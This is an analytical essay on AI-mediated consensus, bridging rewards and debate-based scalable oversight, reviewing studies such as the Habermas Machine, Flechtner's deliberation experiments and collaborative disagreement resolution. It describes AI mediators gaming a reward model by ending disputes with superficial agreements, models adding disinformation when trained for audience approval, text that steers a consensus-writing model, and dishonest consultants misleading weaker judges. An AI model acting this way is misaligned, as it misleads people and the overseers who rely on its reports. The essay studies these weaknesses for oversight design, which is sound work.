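A bridging objective works from ratings alone, so it cannot distinguish sound agreement from agreement that is mistaken, forced or manipulated. If 80% of each group accept a statement, the product of the two approval rates is 0.64 and the minimum is 0.80, whether the statement is true or false. Requiring approval from both sides removes many partisan errors, but it leaves the errors that most people in a country or period share. Training on the score could make those shared errors more common, because a false statement that fools both sides can score as high as a true one, while one that fools only one side scores low.

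In 1787, delegates from the Northern and Southern states of the US reached an agreement at the expense of people who had no say in it. Starr's *Cockroaches and Compromise* describes how the Constitution they drafted protected slavery. It counted each enslaved person as three fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the slave states more power. It also required that people who escaped be returned, and stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. According to American Heritage's *Compromise 1* (2026), the framers would never have written and ratified the Constitution without major compromises and an agreement to avoid the issue of slavery.

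The philosopher Avishai Margalit calls an agreement "to establish or maintain an inhuman regime" a "rotten compromise", and holds that not even peace justifies one. Levinson's *Compromise and Constitutionalism* counts the US Constitution's protection of slavery as an example. Margalit judges compromises only against what was possible at the time, but as Starr notes, abolition was already a realistic option in 1787. Some delegates opposed slavery, so they did not all make the same moral mistake, but they shared an interest in forming a union, and enslaved people suffered for it. A score based on support from both North and South would have favoured the compromise.

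Suppose two groups make up 80% of the people an arrangement affects, and 90% of each approve of it. A third group, the remaining 20%, rejects it unanimously. The minimum approval rate is 0.90 if the developer asks only the first two groups, but the minimum and the product of the rates both fall to zero if the developer asks all three. The first two groups' ratings don't show that a third group is missing, so the developer has to learn about it from another source.

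The omission can be hard to avoid. The virtual citizens' assembly that used the Habermas Machine discussed whether to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK, and all its members already lived there. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that a decision may affect far more people than take part, and suggests that digital systems could include many more of them. This would help include absent residents but could not include people who have yet to be born.

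Habermas (1998) argues that imagining what everybody else would think is no substitute for including them. When people's lives and interests differ greatly, he says, each person must be able to test a norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. On this view, the delegates could not have made up for the absence of enslaved people by thinking about them more carefully.

Even people who are invited to take part may find that the procedure has no place for their objection. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects on public input into AI that OpenAI funded in 2023, including early work on generative social choice and the policy experiments of Konya and colleagues. It lists the need for consensus among six assumptions that the projects largely took for granted. It also describes British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s,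 which required certain kinds of evidence and so sidelined activists who argued about economics instead of safety. A consensus statement on how to run nuclear plants safely might have pleased everyone at such a hearing without addressing the activists' objection.

### Majority verdicts and expert evidence

These objections apply to a majority verdict too. If most judges believe the same falsehood, a debater can win by repeating it, and judges who share an interest can vote for that interest at other people's expense. Tessler and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine may pass on ill-informed or harmful opinions, but reply that other democratic processes have the same weakness.

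A bridging objective does better than a majority vote when the people harmed are present but outnumbered. In the example with three groups, 72% of everyone affected approve of the arrangement, so it wins a majority vote but fails when scored by the lowest approval in any group. Debate has a different advantage because it gives an opponent a reason to attack a popular error, though the attack is rewarded only if it persuades enough judges.

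Organisers can also correct some errors before anyone rates a statement. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly hears from a range of experts, and deliberative polls, which measure a sample's opinions before and after discussion, give participants balanced briefing materials. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests adding an AI assistant that answers each person's questions using either material the organisers have checked or a web search. Participants could also attach notes to one another's factual claims, much as users do on X, and a bridging rule could choose which notes to show everyone.

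Such evidence can help even when both groups make the same mistakes. In the example with 200 statements, suppose the evidence cuts the number of false statements both groups accept from 30 to 10, while they still accept the same 90 true ones. Of the statements both groups accept, the share that are true then rises from 75% to 90%, as much as it would if the groups' mistakes were unrelated.

But somebody has to choose the experts, and experts can share the public's errors. An organiser who picks them badly, or on purpose, can decide the outcome before the discussion starts. The essay warns against "cooking the books" like this, and adds that an assistant which builds rapport with people one at a time has more opportunity to manipulate them. Evidence is also less useful when the problem is a shared interest rather than a lack of information, as it was when the delegates of 1787 protected slavery.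 Testimony about a policy's effects on absent people might change some ratings, but raters can ignore it.

### Deliberation among language models

A statement may also win high approval because it is skilfully worded, even if the people who approve it have done little reasoning. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) approaches this problem by testing whether language models can reason together about questions that have no verifiable answer. It uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies.

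Before and after the discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements of values and beliefs about the topic, and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations.

Suppose two people's considerations correlate at 0.1 and their policy rankings at 0.9. They want the same policies for unrelated reasons, and their index is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Two other people, whose answers correlate at −0.5 on both lists, score the maximum of 1 because they disagree about the policies as much as they do about the considerations. The index therefore rewards what deliberation researchers call meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations bear on policies. People can share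 that understanding and still want different policies.

Flechtner put five model agents in each group and had them discuss a topic for two rounds. The study used 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 configurations of models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Flechtner tested each configuration under three conditions: a survey with no discussion, a short instruction to deliberate, and a longer instruction that spelled out the norms of good deliberation. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. The table compares people with the models that received the longer instruction, but the score for discussion quality is an average across both instructions.

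| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Spread of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in the spread of views | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The models gave reasons, showed respect and engaged with one another about as well as people did in a European deliberative poll. But their index rose less than a third as much as in the human assemblies. The rise was statistically significant in one test, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.004 to 0.076) included zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, came on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner treats differences between individual topics as suggestive because there were only 12.

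The models' views were also about a third as spread out as people's at the start, and discussion moved the models slightly further apart, whereas it brought people closer together. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting spread only to about 9.5. In the transcripts, the agents mostly elaborated on a position they already shared and rarely defended incompatible ones.

In a smaller pilot, Flechtner tried to supply the missing disagreement by sorting real assembly members' answers into clusters, describing each cluster's values and having each agent adopt one description. The spread rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. Agents moved closer on considerations (by 0.066) but not on policies, while people on the same topics had moved more on policies (0.104) than on considerations (0.077). Flechtner infers that the models adjusted their stated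 values to fit the policies they already preferred. That should make values and policies more consistent, but the index did not show this, and 60 discussions by two models are too few to explain why.

These results weaken the case for letting a model speak for absent people. Flechtner also cites a study by Francesco Veri and a colleague that gave the same kind of survey to 54 models and 526 people. The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34, although 31 of the models did about as well as people. The models in both studies were off-the-shelf, and those in Flechtner's experiment date from 2025, so newer or specially trained models might do better.

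### What endorsement leaves open

Flechtner applies the same distinction to the Habermas Machine. Its participants ranked statements highly, perhaps because they had considered one another's views and reasoned their way to common ground, or perhaps because the model had found a framing that everyone could accept. Flechtner says that endorsement cannot show which of these happened, but does not say that the machine's published results are wrong.

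The model experiments do not directly support this claim, because in the Habermas Machine's studies people held the opinions and a model only wrote the drafts. But the argument does not depend on those experiments, since two groups can give a statement the same ratings after very different amounts of thought.

Group members' positions moved closer together after the machine's mediation, but not after they had only read one another's opinions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This makes it unlikely that many of them felt forced to agree. The wording could still have swayed them, since people can be persuaded by an attractive phrase without feeling pressured.

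Flechtner suggests surveying Habermas Machine participants with the Deliberative Reason Index or a similar measure. If the machine helps people reason together, their considerations and policy preferences should fit together better after mediation. If it only finds acceptable wording, endorsement could rise while the index stays the same. Nobody has reported such a test of the machine. The index would not detect a shared injustice. People who consistently put their own prosperity first and choose policies accordingly can score 1, and Flechtner grants that the measure leaves out questions of power.

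### Volpe, Mouffe and the uses of conflict

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but uses Habermas's own theory to object to the Habermas Machine. According to the summary in Zaghouani (2026), *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal of deliberation. The argument also holds that people need to exercise communicative autonomy, which they lose if they cannot contest how others represent their views.

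Tessler and colleagues describe Habermas as proposing that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Even on that reading, agreement that people reach by arguing freely is some evidence about the arguments, but when a system aims for agreement by drafting 16 statements and selecting the one it predicts people will accept, their agreement may only show that the selection worked.

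Habermas's theory ties the validity of norms to agreement among participants in a practical discourse. The machine's users never answer one another, so a defender of the machine cannot appeal to the theory simply because they agree. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) identifies a related imbalance in conversations with chatbots. A chatbot can influence what a person decides, but the influence is not reciprocal, because the chatbot adapts to the person's words without the self-reflection on norms that Habermas's theory requires.

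Other critics think too much agreement can be harmful. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued in 1999 that every consensus reflects a temporary balance of power and excludes somebody. She wanted democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She also warned that people lose interest in politics when they see no real alternatives. On this account, a statement on immigration that everyone can sign may hide the choice voters most need to make.

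In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that conflict is valuable because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind an opponent's position. The Habermas Machine's private exchanges avoid this conflict, and its developers did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. Sætra also worries that people may examine a machine's statement less critically if they think it is neutral. This worry has some basis, since outside readers judged the machine's statements less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion.

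Palomo Hernández concludes that the design "narrows the realm of the political" and gives people a secondary role. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the habit of treating democratic problems as technical ones. These objections to replacing public argument with a machine are weaker against a developer choosing between two drafts of a chatbot's answer, because no public argument would otherwise have taken place.

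Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, and cite Mouffe themselves. They reply that people may still hold different views after agreeing on a statement. A group statement can report a range of opinions, and members may endorse it because they think the process that produced it was fair, even when it does not match their own view. They call this a form of "settled disagreement". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes common ground as the claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and leave the decision to a later vote or negotiation.

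The evidence gives this reply some support, since most members said their own view had not changed. But the selection procedure doesn't require a statement to mention the remaining disagreement, and a draft that leaves it out will win if members are likely to rank it higher. Tessler and colleagues also present the reduced division within groups as a benefit, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that lasting disagreement is acceptable.

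Zaghouani proposes to make the disagreement compulsory. Every draft would include a line naming the conflicts of value that remain and at least one criticism from a minority. The system would then choose the draft with the highest score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how closely the text matches each cluster of opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters. Erasure rises when the text omits an important criticism. Organisers and participants would agree beforehand on limits for the four weights. Each person could challenge about three passages per round, and members of underrepresented clusters could challenge more. People would have to ratify the final text.

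Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint and has not tested it with a group. The formula detects a criticism by how similar the wording is, so a writer could raise the score by mentioning a minority's objection and dismissing it in the same sentence. The right to challenge a passage would then matter more than the formula.

### Exaggerated ratings and false rankings

So far, the participants have answered honestly, but some may answer dishonestly if a statement will affect policy. Suppose seven people rate three drafts that propose keeping, lowering or raising an immigration quota. The table shows their honest ratings from 1 to 7.

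| Members | Keep | Lower | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who prefer to keep it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Two who prefer to raise it | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Three who prefer to lower it | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **5.29** | 4.86 | 3.14 |

When everyone rates honestly, "keep" has the highest mean rating and wins. If one of the three people who prefer "lower" exaggerates, rating "lower" 7 instead of 6, "keep" 2 instead of 5 and "raise" 1 instead of 2, the mean for "lower" rises to 5.00 and the mean for "keep" falls to 4.86. That one person has changed the winner to "lower". Choosing the draft with the highest minimum rating is no safer. With honest ratings, "keep" wins with a minimum of 5, but the same exaggeration cuts its minimum to 2, and "lower" wins with 3.

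The exaggeration has no effect under a ranking rule, because the member still ranks "lower" first, "keep" second and "raise" third. "Keep" beats "lower" by four votes to three and "raise" by five to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. The essay by members of the machine's team gives this as a reason for preferring rankings, since adding up strengths of preference may reward people who overstate them.

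Members can still gain by ranking the drafts dishonestly. If all three supporters of "lower" put "keep" last, below a draft they like less, "raise" beats "keep" by five to two. "Lower" still beats "raise" by five to two, and "keep" still beats "lower" by four to three, so each draft loses to one of the others. The Schulze method gives the least weight to the narrowest victory, which is that of "keep" over "lower", so "lower" wins. This takes three people acting together instead of one, and it can leave them worse off. If the two supporters of "keep" respond by putting "lower" last, "raise" beats both other drafts, although five of the seven members honestly consider it the worst.

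Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a ranking rule picks one winner without using chance, and any of three or more options can win, then either one voter always decides the winner or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. A designer can only make successful false rankings rarer or harder to plan.

Bridging objectives also give whole groups an incentive to withhold approval strategically. In the earlier example of statements P, Q and R, 95% of group A and 30% of group B approved of P, and R won under the minimum with 60% approval in each group. If enough members of A withhold approval from Q and R to bring A's approval of both below 30%, P wins with a minimum of 30%. A rule meant to protect group B then selects the statement B likes least. On Community Notes, attackers can fake the groups themselves by building up suitable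 rating histories.

In the Habermas Machine, people can also misstate their views in writing. The system predicts each member's ranking from the opinion that member wrote, so a false opinion can produce a false vote in the simulated election. Someone who is satisfied with the first draft may still gain by criticizing it, because revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

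According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the machine relies on participants being sincere, and they might learn to manipulate it with repeated use. The essay calls for tests by deliberate attackers, ways to detect insincere answers and rules that reward honesty. It adds that strategic voting can sometimes help people form coalitions. Human meetings have the same problem, and Tessler and colleagues observe that some people take extreme positions in them to gain influence. The experiments on the machine don't show how common lying would be in a real decision, because nothing depended on their results.

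### Steering the model that writes the statement

A participant who exaggerates misrepresents their own views, but text can also interfere with how the model writes the statement for everyone else. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) finds that text supplied to a consensus-writing model can steer the statement away from what the group as a whole thinks. The risk is greatest when opinion is evenly split. Defences reduce this risk but do not remove it, and some also change statements when nobody has attacked the system.

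This pattern is awkward because evenly split groups have the most use for a mediator. A steered statement is also hardest to notice in these groups. If nine in ten members oppose a policy, a statement in favour of it will look wrong to almost everyone, but if the group is evenly split, a statement that leans either way will seem plausible to half of the members.

Members can rank a distorted statement last, but one successful attack could affect every statement they see. Gudiño-Rosero suggests letting people check summaries of the group's opinions before the model writes anything. Another suggestion is to write statements for small local groups and then combine them, which would limit how much any one attack can change. The Habermas Machine's developers proposed a layered procedure of this kind.

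## Putting a bridging reward inside debate

A developer could try to keep an opposing debater but reward approval from both sides of a dispute. Nobody appears to have trained debaters on the approval of opposed groups of people, so the four designs in the table are proposals that combine parts researchers have tested separately.

| Design | What the systems do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Two debaters agree on one text | Both receive its lowest approval in any group |
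| Rival statements | Each debater proposes a text and attacks the other's | The debater whose text has wider approval wins |
| Writer and critic | One system writes a text and the other looks for faults | The writer earns approval, and the critic earns a reward for objections that judges uphold |
| Facts first | Debaters argue about the facts, then a writer drafts a statement on the rest | A verdict reward for the facts, and approval for the statement |

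All four need a disputed question, written opinions from people on each side, and ratings of the texts the systems produce. The examples below score a text by its approval in the group that likes it least, but a developer could choose another bridging objective.

Collecting the ratings would be expensive. Gudiño-Rosero trained a consensus-writing model for 4,500 steps, with six drafts for each prompt. If each step used one new prompt, that makes 27,000 drafts, and having 20 people rate each draft would take 540,000 ratings. Instead of rewarding approval, Gudiño-Rosero avoided this cost by rewarding things a program can compute, such as whether the statement matched the majority's position.

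In practice, a reward model would have to predict most of the ratings. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* reports an experiment in which 42 people each wrote an opinion on abortion and rated five statements about it. The researchers measured the probability a language model assigned to each statement when given the person's opinion. This crude prediction correlated only weakly with the person's ratings, though the correlation rose as the model was given more of the opinion. A model trained on people's rankings, like the Habermas Machine's, should do better. But debaters would train against it for thousands of steps, which would give them many chances to find its mistakes.

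### A joint statement with a shared reward

In this design, the debaters start on opposite sides, exchange proposals and agree on one text. Members of each group rate it, and both debaters receive the lower of the two approval rates as their reward. A debater can no longer gain by ignoring or insulting the smaller group, because that group's rating may determine the reward for both.

The debaters also cannot gain by exposing a weakness in the text. Suppose they have drafted V, "policy should be fair to everyone", which 90% of each group approve of. The alternative is Q, a more specific policy that 75% of group A and 55% of group B approve of. Each debater's reward is 0.90 for V and 0.55 for Q. If one debater points out that V is empty and gets the pair to adopt Q instead, both debaters' rewards fall by 0.35.

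Multiplying the reward by a content score would put Q ahead, but both debaters would then benefit from a text that only looks specific, and neither would benefit from revealing this to the scorer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) combines two rewards in a similar way to train a single model. A language-model judge rates each answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), with the highest reward at 3, and scores its helpfulness separately. An unhelpful answer gets no reward, however balanced it is. The trained model scored higher on political consistency than every frontier model in the comparison. But its reward for balance came from a language model, so we can't infer from this result what liberals and conservatives would accept.

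*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) describes the closest existing system to the joint statement. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, took opposing personas, such as one that wanted to minimise cost and another to maximise quality. They negotiated over 1,100 invented dilemmas, for up to seven turns each. Only one copy learned from the results, while the other stayed fixed during each negotiation. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had reached a concrete agreement and scored the final plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failure to agree earned zero.

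During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another model, GPT-5.2, preferred the trained model's handling of conflicts to the original's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons it decided consistently. Anantaprayoon and colleagues used no human ratings and warn that faster agreement may indicate premature compromise.

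One of their examples illustrates the danger. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime that somebody else is in prison for. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model advises the therapist to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, which it says will free the innocent person and preserve the therapeutic relationship. Both personas can accept that advice, but if the client refuses to confess, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice for the prisoner.

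*ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators in legal disputes, reports a similar shortcut. Some mediators exploited the reward model by ending the dialogue early with a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. They looked efficient because they used fewer turns, but a measure that tracked each party separately exposed the problem.

### Rival statements

Competition could restore some of the missing scrutiny. Each debater proposes a statement and criticises the other's. Members of both groups read the exchange and rate the two statements. The debater whose statement has the higher minimum approval gets +1, and the other gets −1.

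A debater now gains as much by scaring people away from a sound claim in the rival text as by exposing a false one. Suppose one debater proposes Q, which scores 0.55, and the other proposes R, which scores 0.60 because 60% of each group approve of it. Q's debater can win by lowering R's approval by slightly more than five points in either group, and can choose whichever group is easier to alarm.

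Empty statements still do well, since V's score of 0.90 is higher than Q's or R's. An opponent can point out that V is empty, but people may keep approving of a platitude even when they recognise it as one. Asking them which of the two statements they prefer could help. Each statement's score would then be its share of the preferences in the group where it does worse. Given the approval rates above, as many as 85% of group A and 65% of group B could prefer Q to V, so Q could win in both groups. But if everyone in A preferred one statement and everyone in B the other, both would score zero and neither debater would learn anything.

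A judge that compares answers may also be easier to exploit. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions to a mathematics problem instead of one. The solver learned to fool the judge faster, because the judge based its preferences on things other than correctness.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how competing for approval affects honesty. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages, and the models learned from the message that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the election task, the trained Llama model won about 55% of contests against its original version. The share of its statements that contained disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, although it was instructed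 to stay truthful. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with Llama.

El and Zou's reward followed the majority, so it could favour a populist attack that the minority hated. A score based on the least satisfied group would penalise that attack, but it would still reward a false claim that pleases both groups, unless the rival debater exposes the claim and the readers care that it is false.

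### A writer and a paid critic

A developer can also separate the two jobs and pay for each directly:

1. The writer reads both groups' opinions and drafts a statement.
2. The critic either stays silent or makes one short objection, claiming that the statement is false, empty or unfair to a group. It must cite evidence, such as a source, a case that the statement fails to settle, or passages from people's opinions.
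3. The writer replies.
4. Judges from both groups vote on whether to uphold the objection. The share who uphold it, in whichever group upholds it less, is u.
5. Other members of the groups rate the statement. If its lowest group approval is a, the writer receives a × (1 − u). The critic receives u − 0.2 for objecting and zero for staying silent.

Suppose u is 0.8 when the critic calls V empty and 0.1 when it calls Q empty. The table compares these rewards with those for a joint statement, where we assume the debaters replace V with Q after a sound objection and change nothing after a groundless one.

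| Statement and response | Joint statement, each debater | Writer | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, nobody objects | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| V, somebody calls it empty | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Q, nobody objects | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Q, somebody calls it empty | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

With a joint statement, objecting to V lowers each debater's reward from 0.90 to 0.55. A critic rewarded for sound objections gains 0.60 by making the same objection. Once the critic learns to make it, the writer earns only 0.18 from V and does better with Q. The critic doesn't object to Q because it would lose 0.10 for a groundless objection.

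Deducting 0.2 from the critic's reward for objecting discourages groundless objections. Kenton and colleagues gave their critic 1 minus the solver's reward. Under that rule, a groundless objection to Q would raise the critic's reward from 0.45 to about 0.50, so the critic would always object. Their critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the problem, which sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. With a deduction, most of those quibbles would lower the critic's reward.

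Letting the critic stay silent is risky. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did debates with a critic that was not learning alongside the solver. Silence resembles a draw, so a developer would need to check that the penalty for criticizing does not remove too much of the pressure on the writer.

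To calculate u, take the share of judges in each group who uphold the objection and use the lower of the two. If u were the share of all judges, the critic could object that an immigration quota is too high, win every vote in one group and none in the other, and score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for restating the dispute. Under the lower-share rule, that objection gains the critic nothing.

But scoring by the lower share can also block a fair objection. If a statement omits group B's main reason, 90% of B but only 10% of A might uphold the objection, so the critic would lose by raising it. If the group whose reason was omitted decided alone, each group could veto any statement. It would be better to ask the judges whether members of B wrote about this reason and whether the statement mentions it. People in A can answer both questions without finding the reason convincing.

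The writer's reply probably helps most when the judges are weak. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a reply. The reply did not improve the normal judge's accuracy. The replies were also unpleasant to read, with text in capital letters and accusations against the critic.

### Using debate to check an AI mediator

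Whether a mediator's summary reflects what people wrote is largely a question of fact, even if those people disagree about values, so debate is better suited to checking the summary than to deciding the policy. Elasky and colleagues describe debate as a targeted tool for domains where answers can be verified, and checking a summary fits that description better than most value questions do.

A mediator's summary needs more checking as the group gets larger. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a mediator summarising 1,000 opinions might invent some of them, and suggests training another model to critique the statement or having models debate it. It cites a 2022 study in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries.

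Suppose a mediator states that residents broadly support a higher immigration quota. A critic replies that 300 of the 1,000 residents opposed it for reasons the statement omits. The mediator answers that most of those 300 objected only to the timetable. The two systems can then narrow their dispute to a handful of opinions, which a judge can read in a few minutes.

Minority opinions are a good place for the critic to start. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Participants said whether they considered their own opinion a minority view. Summaries from every model tested represented these minority opinions less well than other opinions.

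A debate can establish that a summary left out the reasons of 300 people, but not how much space those reasons deserved. People from the groups would therefore still have to rate the corrected statement.

### Settling the facts first

A developer could also use debate for the factual part of a dispute and a bridging objective for the rest:

1. The debaters list the claims on which the answer depends and say which of them are factual.
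2. They debate each disputed factual claim, and the judges' verdict determines the reward.
3. A writer drafts a statement that relies only on factual claims the debates have settled.
4. Both groups rate the statement, and a critic may challenge it as in the previous design.
5. If no specific statement gets enough approval, the system reports the crux instead.

Debaters discussing the death penalty might begin with deterrence. If the judges find no good evidence that executions reduce murders, the statement cannot include that claim. If no statement on the remaining question satisfies both sides, the system reports the crux, which is whether any crime can justify killing a prisoner.

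This design gives debaters a reason to present values as facts. For example, "Executions are unnecessary" sounds factual, but its truth depends on what one thinks punishment is for. A debater who gets it onto the list of factual claims can win a verdict that it is true, and the final statement must then be written as if it were. Requiring judges from both groups to accept each claim as factual would make this harder.

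Mistakes also accumulate. If judges settle each claim correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will settle three claims all correctly only 73% of the time. A well-liked statement may then rest on a false premise that everybody believes was verified in debate.

### Collaborative Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative way of finding the crux, and presented the results at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Two strong models, called consultants, answer a question independently. If their answers differ, they go through the following steps for up to five turns:

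1. Each consultant reads both arguments and identifies the crux, which may be a disputed premise, a step of reasoning or a smaller question.
2. It updates its confidence in the two answers.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and writes a new argument.
4. If the answers now match, the discussion ends.

A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a final answer. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, each consultant had to defend its first answer throughout.

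The paper proves three theorems about this process. The first concerns when consulting stronger models can be guaranteed never to hurt a judge and sometimes to help. Such a guarantee requires the judge to be less capable than at least one of the consultants. The second shows that the judge's ability matters little when the consultants nearly always agree. Leaving out small errors, the judge's accuracy is

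accuracy ≈ P(both right) + q × P(still divided)

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right answer from two. If the consultants are rarely still divided, the second term almost vanishes.

According to the third theorem, a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with disagreement resolution as with debate if the consultants are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Jiang and colleagues measure calibration by β, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They prove that both consultants end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β. A very weak judge in a debate is right about half the time, so the proof requires β below 1/16.

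The experiments do not meet that condition. The consultants could report only high, medium or low confidence, which the researchers counted as 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Even a consultant that was always right and always reported high confidence would have a β of 0.0625. The measured scores were about 0.1 for correct moves and 0.5 for mistaken ones. The theorem explains why the method might work, but the evidence that it did comes from the experiments.

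Jiang and colleagues used 620 multiple-choice questions on which the two consultants disagreed and one was right. The questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the average percentage of right answers.

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
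|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge with separate advice from both | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and test. Most of the overall advantage came from GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. With GPT-4o and Claude, reading separate advice from both consultants worked slightly better than either kind of discussion. Always trusting the better consultant would have beaten disagreement resolution overall, though a judge might not know which one was better. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each consultant started out right about half the time, disagreement resolution still won in 11 of 12 combinations.

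When the consultants agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. This is a problem when the shared answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe an "agreement trap", in which the consultant with the right answer adopts the wrong one. This often happened with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were right about 38% of the time after disagreement resolution, compared with 57% when they read separate advice. Since this pair almost always agreed in the end, they must have agreed on the wrong answer in about six cases out of ten.

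A record of the discussion helps with some of these errors. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which an AI radiologist correctly reported enlarged ventricles on a scan. Two other AI specialists called them normal, and the system followed the majority without rechecking the image. An auditor could find the correct dissent in the record. In another case, all the agents agreed on a wrong answer, and the audit did not flag it because none of them had dissented.

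Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say dishonest models would make both methods similarly vulnerable, but they did not test such models. Debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing a lie. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest consultant can repeat a wrong answer until the honest one adopts it, and the honest one gains nothing by holding out. The researchers also ran both methods without training any models. Rewarding consultants for agreeing would bring back the problem with the joint statement.

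Because every question in these experiments had a known answer, Jiang and colleagues could count each change in a consultant's answer as a correction or a mistake. This would not work for two models that came to agree about the death penalty, where there is no known answer to check against.

### When models agree about everyday dilemmas

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models discuss moral questions without known answers. They used the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model in a pair assigned blame, read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

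The models differed greatly in how often they changed a verdict. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its discussions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude changed in 28.2%. When GPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed 1,000 dilemmas, GPT changed its verdict in 0.6% and Gemini in 41.2%. They agreed at once on 53.6% of the dilemmas and later agreed on another 29.0%, nearly always because Gemini changed its verdict. GPT had cleared the person asking in about 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% for Gemini, so agreement tended to favour GPT's more lenient view.

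GPT stuck to its own verdict more in some formats than in others. When the models answered in turn, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time if GPT did. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to give some weight to reaching consensus, GPT changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini.

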